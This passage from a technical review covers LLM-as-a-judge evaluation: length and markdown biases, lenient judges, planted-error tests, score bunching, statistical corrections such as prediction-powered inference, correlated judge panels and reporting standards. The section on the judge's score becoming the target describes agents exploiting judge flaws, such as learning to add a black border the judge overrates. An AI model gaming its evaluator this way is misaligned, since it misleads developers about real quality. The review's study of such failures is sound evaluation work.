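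Soumik tested length more directly in the April 2026 study of bias-reduction methods. A model expanded 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts, so the right verdict was always a tie. The score is the share of verdicts favoring the longer version minus the share favoring the shorter one.

| Judge | Length score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
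| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

The standard error can be as large as 0.14 with 50 pairs, so Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o may be neutral. The test is also imperfect, because in 16 pairs the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. In a second test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so they can tell when extra length adds something.

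The old warning that judges reward padding therefore still applies to some models from 2024 and 2025, but the newest models tested are more likely to penalize it. Because length can raise or lower a grade, a team has to test its own judge. For figure analysis, the team could pad 50 paragraphs without adding claims, shorten another 50 without removing any, and record the average change in each grade.

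### Headings and bullet points

Format had a larger effect than length on most of Soumik's judges. For each of 50 questions, the judges compared the same answer in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. The *style bias* is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. Without ties, a score of 0.76 means that markdown won 88% of the time.

The scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. These scores come from the revised paper; the earlier range was 0.76 to 0.92. The original test always showed the markdown version first, while the revision averages over both orders.

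People may prefer markdown too, so Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions for 30 of the questions. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same questions, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and four other judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. There were only 60 human verdicts, so 73% isn't clearly different from the human rate, but 97% is.

The average also hides differences between types of question. Claude Sonnet 4 had no preference for creative writing but chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions. Each result comes from only ten questions, but they suggest that the bias is strongest on the material closer to scientific analysis.

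None of the nine methods in the study (a minimal prompt and eight alternatives) removed the style bias. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it most, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but it also moved GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26. The method that combined reasoning, a rubric and both answer orders raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but also slightly increased its style bias, to 0.73.

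Removing the difference before judging, as Soumik recommends, is a more reliable remedy. A short program can strip headings, bullets and bold text from every paragraph without changing a word. The judge would then grade content on the plain version and format on the original.

### Judges that accept nearly everything

Length and style biases lead a judge to favour some outputs over others, while *leniency* is a tendency to accept wrong outputs whatever their style. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore measured leniency in *Beyond Consensus*. Fourteen models wrote feedback on the mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from five of the models, and labels for a sixth already existed.

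Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so this failure hardly affected their overall accuracy. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts 91% of the time, while a program that accepted everything would agree 92.5% of the time.

The problem gets worse as agents improve. Suppose a judge with these two rates grades 1,000 figure analyses by each of four agents.

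| Wrong analyses | Judge's agreement with experts | Agreement from accepting everything | Share of rejected analyses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 68% | 60% | 81% |
| 200 | 82% | 80% | 61% |
| 75 | 91% | 92.5% | 34% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% | 11% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but its agreement with experts rises from 68% to 95% because there are fewer errors to miss. Its rejections also become nearly useless. For the best agent, it rejects 5 of the 20 wrong analyses and 39 correct ones. The judge also understates progress. Going from 200 wrong analyses to 20 raises the share that are correct by 18 percentage points, but the share the judge accepts rises only from 91.8% to 95.6%.

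Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception in the Singapore study. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. With 7.5% of feedback invalid, it would agree with the experts about 82% of the time, less than the more lenient models. A team that chose its judge by percent agreement would therefore reject it, even though it was much better at finding errors.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem if they all miss the same errors. Between 26% and 29% of the invalid feedback was missed by all 14 models. If each model had independently caught 20% of it, only about 4% would have been missed by all of them.

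Some of this leniency may have come from the prompt, which attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant and gave "valid" as the first verdict in its worked example. The 25% shouldn't be assumed to hold for judges in general, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and Jain and colleagues leave other subjects to future work.

*Multimodal QUD* (2026) shows a similar pattern, though it isn't obvious from the headline numbers. GPT-5-mini judged answers to questions about figures in scientific papers and agreed with experts 81.9% of the time. Its precision was 89%, meaning that 89% of the answers it accepted were correct. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of correct answers accepted, was 0.90. If all three numbers describe the same answers, about 85% to 90% of the answers were correct, and the judge accepted more than six in ten of the wrong ones. Accepting every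 answer would have produced a higher F1 score, between 0.92 and 0.95.

### Planted errors

When real errors are rare, researchers can plant some. Each faulty output needs a matching correct one, because a judge that rejects everything would catch every error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges by the share of planted errors they catch minus the share of matching correct answers they flag. On this measure, a judge in the Singapore study that accepts 96% of correct answers and catches 25% of wrong ones would score 21 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 37.

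How well judges detect an error depends greatly on its kind. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) planted over 2,000 false findings in reports on medical images and removed a similar number of true ones. The judges found most of the false findings, but they undercounted the missing ones when a report had more than one. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the best set-ups caught 24.6% and 36.9% of omissions from clinical notes, while wrongly flagging 2.7% and 6.2% of complete notes. In an earlier study, physicians who reviewed notes without the source document did about as well.

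This is a reason for caution about Anagent's completeness grade, which accounted for the largest share of the gain from finetuning. Anagent's judge can compare the agent's answer with the authors' passage, which should make omissions easier to find. But it still has to identify what is missing, and with a list of expected claims it could simply check for each one.

Judges can do much better when the evidence is explicit. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the records of medical agents. A majority vote of judges caught 87% of them, and a rule-based checker caught 71%. Together they caught 97%, so each found errors that the other missed. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% overall but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check.

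Models that judge charts can overlook errors. In one case from *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), a judge accepted a copy of a chart even though the copy was missing some of the data. In another, it confirmed that an agent had made the requested edit but overlooked changes to other parts of the chart.

Planted errors also have to be plausible. CALM tests whether judges notice bad reasoning by replacing the reasoning in an answer with nonsense. In one example, the rewritten answer calculates the price of a magazine by dividing by a number of unicorn horns. A judge that catches this may still miss a misread axis. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a method better suited to figure analysis. It adds one mistake to a response to a visual question but keeps the final answer correct. The mistake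 can be a misread image, an invalid inference or a slip such as a wrong unit. The judge then has to choose between the original and the faulty version, so it can't succeed by checking only the final answer.

To test a judge for an analysis agent, a team could take 50 paragraphs that experts have approved and write three faulty versions of each: one with a wrong value, one without the main trend and one with an exaggerated conclusion. The judge would grade all 200 texts separately. The team would then report how often each kind of error lowers the relevant grade, and how often the judge faults an approved paragraph, which is the false-alarm rate.

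### Scores that bunch together

A judge model can be lenient and give almost everything a high score, or it can keep its scores near the middle of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) studies the second problem in clinical scoring, where it is dangerous because screening decisions depend on the extreme scores.

Sunkavalli found the same pattern in the Brazilian essays. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Part of this would happen even with a perfect judge, because human scores contain errors and the essays with the lowest scores include some that people underrated by mistake. In four other sets of essays, the pattern was clear in two, absent in one and reversed in the last.

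Ratings that cluster near the top can also be correct. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026), the judge and three human annotators each gave Gemini 2.5 mostly ratings between about 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5. The prompt can also affect how often judges give the top score. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that on one numerical range, judges gave the maximum score about 32% to 34% of the time in English, 14% in Chinese and 39% in Japanese.

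Bunching makes good systems harder to compare, whatever its cause. If a judge's scores show only half of each difference in quality but its random errors stay the same size, a study needs four times as many outputs to detect the same improvement. For Anagent's judge, that would mean 1,200 paragraphs per configuration instead of 300. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) also found that judges scored the best outputs least consistently. The judges' rankings of 32 models correlated at 0.99, but their scores for individual outputs correlated at only 0.72.

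To check for bunching, a team can divide the outputs into weak, middling and strong groups and compare the judge's average with the experts' in each. It should use one expert's ratings to form the groups and another's for the comparison. If it uses the same ratings for both, that expert's mistakes will make even an accurate judge seem to avoid the ends of the scale.

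## Correcting, combining and reporting judge scores

Researchers who know how often their judge accepts wrong analyses and rejects correct ones can correct its average score for both kinds of error. The calculation is short, but the corrected average is only as accurate as the error rates used.

### From the observed pass rate to the true one

Suppose a judge passes or fails each figure analysis. Its *sensitivity* is the share of correct analyses it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong analyses it fails. If θ is the true share of correct analyses, the observed pass rate p includes the correct analyses that the judge recognizes and the wrong ones that it misses:

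p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to model judges.

Many of the lenient judges of programming feedback had a sensitivity of about 0.96 and a specificity of about 0.25. If such a judge passes 85% of an agent's analyses, the formula gives 0.10/0.21, so about 48% are correct. The denominator, called *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the observed pass rate by nearly 5, so a pass rate of 84% would give 43%, and 86% would give 52%.

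An observed rate of 60% would give a corrected rate of −71%. A judge that passes 75% of wrong analyses should pass about 75% of an agent's analyses even if all of them are wrong. A rate well below that means the judge is stricter with these analyses than it was with programming feedback, so the error rates borrowed from that setting don't apply.

A plausible corrected estimate doesn't show that the borrowed rates apply. Suppose the judge's true specificity for figure analyses is 0.50, and 70% of the analyses are correct. The judge will pass about 82% of them. Correcting with the borrowed rates gives 34%, which is further from the true 70% than the uncorrected 82% is.

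### Intervals, and when to ignore the judge

Measuring the error rates on the right task takes expert labels, and a limited number of labels leaves some uncertainty. Lee and colleagues include it in the variance of the corrected rate:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

Here q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ the specificity, n the number of analyses that only the judge scored, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of analyses that experts labelled correct and wrong.

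Suppose experts label 200 analyses, about half of them wrong, and the lenient judge scores 300 more. The 95% interval around 48% then runs from roughly 18% to 78%. The 200 expert labels alone would give a narrower interval, about 41% to 55%, so the team would do better to discard this judge's scores.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge is more precise than the same number of expert labels used directly. If judging is free and sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 for the judge to be more precise. If both are 0.90, it is more precise when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini, Anagent's judge, was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, but nobody has published its sensitivity and specificity for figure analysis.

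### Using a small expert sample to correct a large judged one

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) avoids the division by J. Experts score a random sample of the outputs, the judge scores all of them, and the corrected average is

expert average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the sample).

For example, experts might give 50 of an agent's paragraphs an average of 68. The judge gives the same 50 an average of 64 and the remaining paragraphs 62. This suggests that the 50 paragraphs were slightly better than the rest, so with λ = 1 the estimate drops from 68 to 66. With λ = 0, the judge's scores have no effect on the estimate. A tuned version, PPI++, chooses λ from the data and sets it close to 0 when the judge is uninformative. For the lenient judge above, it would give an interval of about 7 points either way, practically the same as using the experts'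 scores alone. PPI also works directly on graded scores, whereas the sensitivity formula needs a full table of the judge's grades against the experts'.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using about 10% of the votes as the expert sample. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the sensitivity formula and 27 to 30 with PPI++. For some combinations of judge and models, the uncorrected intervals missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits.

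PPI++ is clearly the better correction here, but the judges were poor, with a J of 0.14 to 0.46, and seem to have added nothing. An ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 sampled votes alone would be only about 24 to 26 points wide.

What a better judge adds depends on its correlation with experts, ρ, across individual outputs. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the effective number of expert scores as

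n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)],

where experts score n of N outputs. The table applies this to 50 expert scores.

| Judge's correlation with experts | Effective number, 300 outputs | Effective number, 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 59 | 61 |
| 0.63 | 75 | 80 |
| 0.80 | 107 | 128 |
| 0.90 | 154 | 217 |

GPT-5 reached a correlation of 0.43 on charts without a reference in *VisJudge-Bench*, and the best judges of scientific visualizations in the study by Ai and colleagues reached about 0.80. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which is a correlation of 0.63, and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. By that rule, GPT-5 would be dropped as a judge of the *VisJudge-Bench* charts. The visualization judges would be kept, and with 300 or more images they would more than double the value of 50 expert scores.

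The outputs that experts score for this correction have to be a random sample. A team can't use the paragraphs on which the judge and a metric disagree most, because the judge probably errs on them more than usual, though they are good for finding out what is wrong with the judge. It also can't use outputs on which it tuned the judge's prompt. Arawjo advises getting at least 30 expert scores for each system, and scoring the same items for every system when all of them did the same tasks. A team that uses earlier results to decide what to label next needs a special version of the method, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

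### Why each system needs its own expert labels

Collecting 30 labels for each of Anagent's 20 configurations would require 600 labels, so reusing one set across configurations would save work. Lee and colleagues favour the sensitivity formula partly because, unlike PPI, it remains valid when a new set of outputs contains a different share of correct ones. However, the judge must still make errors at the same rates on the new outputs as on the labelled ones.

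Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption on biology questions answered by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

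Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but produced an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ gave the right direction, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too high and its interval also excluded the true value. Fiedler takes this as a sign of how hard the problem becomes with a poor judge. A simpler explanation may be that the sample of labelled answers was unlucky. PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labels when the judge is this weak, and using a second judge gave nearly the same estimate.

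A high agreement rate doesn't remove the need for correction. In one of Arawjo's examples, six models from six developers scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average score agreed with trained raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66. In a standard test, the judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06, on a scale of 1 to 5. After correction with 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

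Arawjo also reports from simulations that the risk of such false findings is often greatest at very high agreement. When a judge has little random error, a small, consistent bias is easier to detect and shows up in the test as a real difference. A less accurate judge would not necessarily be safer, because the danger comes from a bias that differs between the groups, as it might between Anagent before and after finetuning.

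### Can the judge replace an expert?

Some researchers want to use a judge in place of an additional human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out each human annotator in turn and tests whether the model matches the remaining annotators about as well as that person did, with some allowance for its lower cost. The model passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the annotators.

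The original test requires the same people to label every item, so it would work only within a field for Anagent, whose experts differed from field to field. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the model passes if there is enough evidence that disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by less than 10%. For example, if the humans' alpha is 0.70, it must stay above 0.67 after the replacement.

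Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), and in 47% when each used its best prompt. The 47% figure is probably optimistic, because picking the best of five prompts gives a model five chances to pass. Around 100 items were often enough for the test, so the 300 agent analyses that Guo and colleagues' experts rated should suffice. But a judge could pass and still favour one family of agents, because the test measures agreement over the whole collection.

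### Combining the judge with other measures

A program should check whatever it can check exactly, such as the settings behind an image, and the judge should handle the rest. Running the program first also reduces the number of wrong outputs that a lenient judge passes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 passes 918 of them. If a program first removes 120 of the wrong outputs and no correct ones, the judge passes 828, much closer to the true 800. However, the 80 remaining errors may be subtler than the ones the program caught, and the judge may miss more than 75% of them. The judge's error rates therefore have to be measured on outputs that have already passed the program.

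A weighted average of a judge's score and a metric is harder to justify, because the same weights can give the judge more influence in one comparison than in another. The judge's scores for Anagent's six untrained models are about eight times as spread out as their metric scores, so in an equally weighted average the judge would have about eight times as much influence on their ranking. Finetuning Qwen3-VL-4B raised both scores by about the same number of points, so the two would count almost equally in that comparison. Rescaling each measure by its spread would help, but then adding one very bad system to the study would change every system's score.

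Separate scores avoid this and let a reader see that completeness rose a lot and accuracy hardly at all. If a team needs one number, expert ratings can supply the weights. Chen and colleagues point out that the best way to use a judge's score is to predict the expert's score from it. A team could use one set of expert ratings to fit a formula that predicts them from the judge's grades, the program's checks and the length of the text, and then correct the formula's predictions with a second, random set. With that correction, poorly chosen weights would make the result less precise but would not bias it.

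### Panels of judges

Several judges should be better than one if they make different mistakes. How much better depends on the average correlation between their errors, r. For k judges, the effective number of independent judges is

k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be wrong together.

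The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two related collections, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli tried weighting the votes by accuracy and using a standard statistical method for combining raters. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

The panel can still be useful when there are no expert labels to show which judge is best. The average judge in the first test was right on only 67.5% of items, so a team picking a judge at random would have gained about 4.5 percentage points on average by using the panel instead. People also disagreed on many of the items, and some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

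Newer models share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, each with one answer known to be better.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
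| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The third panel has judges from three developers, yet they share more errors than the three Gemini models do. Choosing judges from different developers is still a sensible way to guard against judges favouring models from their own family, but it does little to prevent errors that all the leading models make, such as reporting the nearest labelled tick on an axis.

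The most independent panel is not always the most accurate. The mixed panel has the highest effective number of judges but is less accurate than the panel of the three leading models. On a second collection, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%. A team can choose a panel for its own task by comparing the candidates on outputs that experts have scored.

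Adding judges to a panel also doesn't increase the sample size. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs, a test that treats their 1,000 votes as independent observations will exaggerate the evidence. In Hossain and colleagues' resampled data, such a test found a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted once. Averaging can't remove a bias that the judges share, as the six judges of the student essays show.

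### When the judge's score becomes the target

Developers use judge scores to evaluate agents, and also to train them, pick the best of several drafts or decide when to stop revising. Selecting outputs by an imperfect score makes the scores of the selected outputs too high, even if nobody tries to exploit the score.

Suppose drafts differ in quality with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the judge's errors also have a standard deviation of 10. An agent writes 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest judge score. That draft's score will be about 25 points above the average draft's, but its quality will be only about 12.5 points above. The other 12.5 points are judge error, because the highest-scoring draft tends to be one that the judge overrates.

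Rare errors cause a different problem, because they are more likely to appear when an agent chooses among more drafts. If one draft in 100 has a feature that the judge overrates, such as the black border that raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores for pictures, an agent choosing among 4 drafts will have at least one such draft about 4% of the time. With 100 drafts, this rises to 63%. Choosing among more drafts can then make the chosen draft worse even as its score rises. Training an agent on the judge's scores can have the same effect, since the agent will learn to add a border if doing so is rewarded.

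Mimosa's judge-guided refinement is a mild example, as it didn't help with Claude Haiku 4.5. Legrand and colleagues could detect the failure only because they had success checks that were not used in the refinement. Anagent's design is weaker in this respect because its critic uses the same criteria as the judge.

Error rates measured before the selection can't be used to correct scores after it. Suppose 400 of 1,000 analyses are wrong and the lenient judge filters them. It passes 876, of which 300 are wrong. If the same judge then scores those 876 and repeats its verdicts, it will pass them all. Its specificity on this set is 0, and no formula can recover the true share of correct analyses, 66%, from its scores.

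The final evaluation therefore needs a measure that the developers didn't optimize for. A judge model from another developer is only partly independent, because the leading models share many errors. Fresh expert scores for a random sample of the finished system's outputs are better, as are program checks that the agent couldn't access during development. If the developers choose another version because of the result, they have optimized for that measure too and need a new sample.

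### What a report should state

Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Readers of a study that relies on a judge need at least the following.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Judge | The exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and any reasoning setting |
| Prompt | The full text, with the rubric and answer form, and which outputs the team used to develop it |
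| Inputs | Whether the judge received the figure, at what resolution, and whether it also had the authors' passage, data or code |
| Runs | The number per output, how the team combined them, and how many responses it couldn't read |
| Order | For pairs, the results in both orders, with flips and ties; for single outputs, the order of images and criteria |
| Agreement with experts | Item-level agreement for each dimension within each system, the number of experts and how the team sampled the outputs; for pass-or-fail verdicts, sensitivity and specificity |
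| Intervals | Whether the scores are raw or corrected, the method, and whether the intervals include uncertainty from the expert sample |
| Relations | Any shared developer, base model or training data between the judge and the judged systems, and any use of the judge or its rubric to train, select or revise outputs |

Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature 0 with caching switched off, because caching returns the same answer each time even if the model's own answers would vary. They also warn that companies can change a hosted model without changing its name. Teams should therefore publish the judge's raw responses so that later researchers can reanalyse them even if the same model is no longer available.

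Fiedler also advises authors to weaken their claim if J is low or clearly differs between the systems, instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result. In that case, the data may support only the statement that "the judge scored system A higher".
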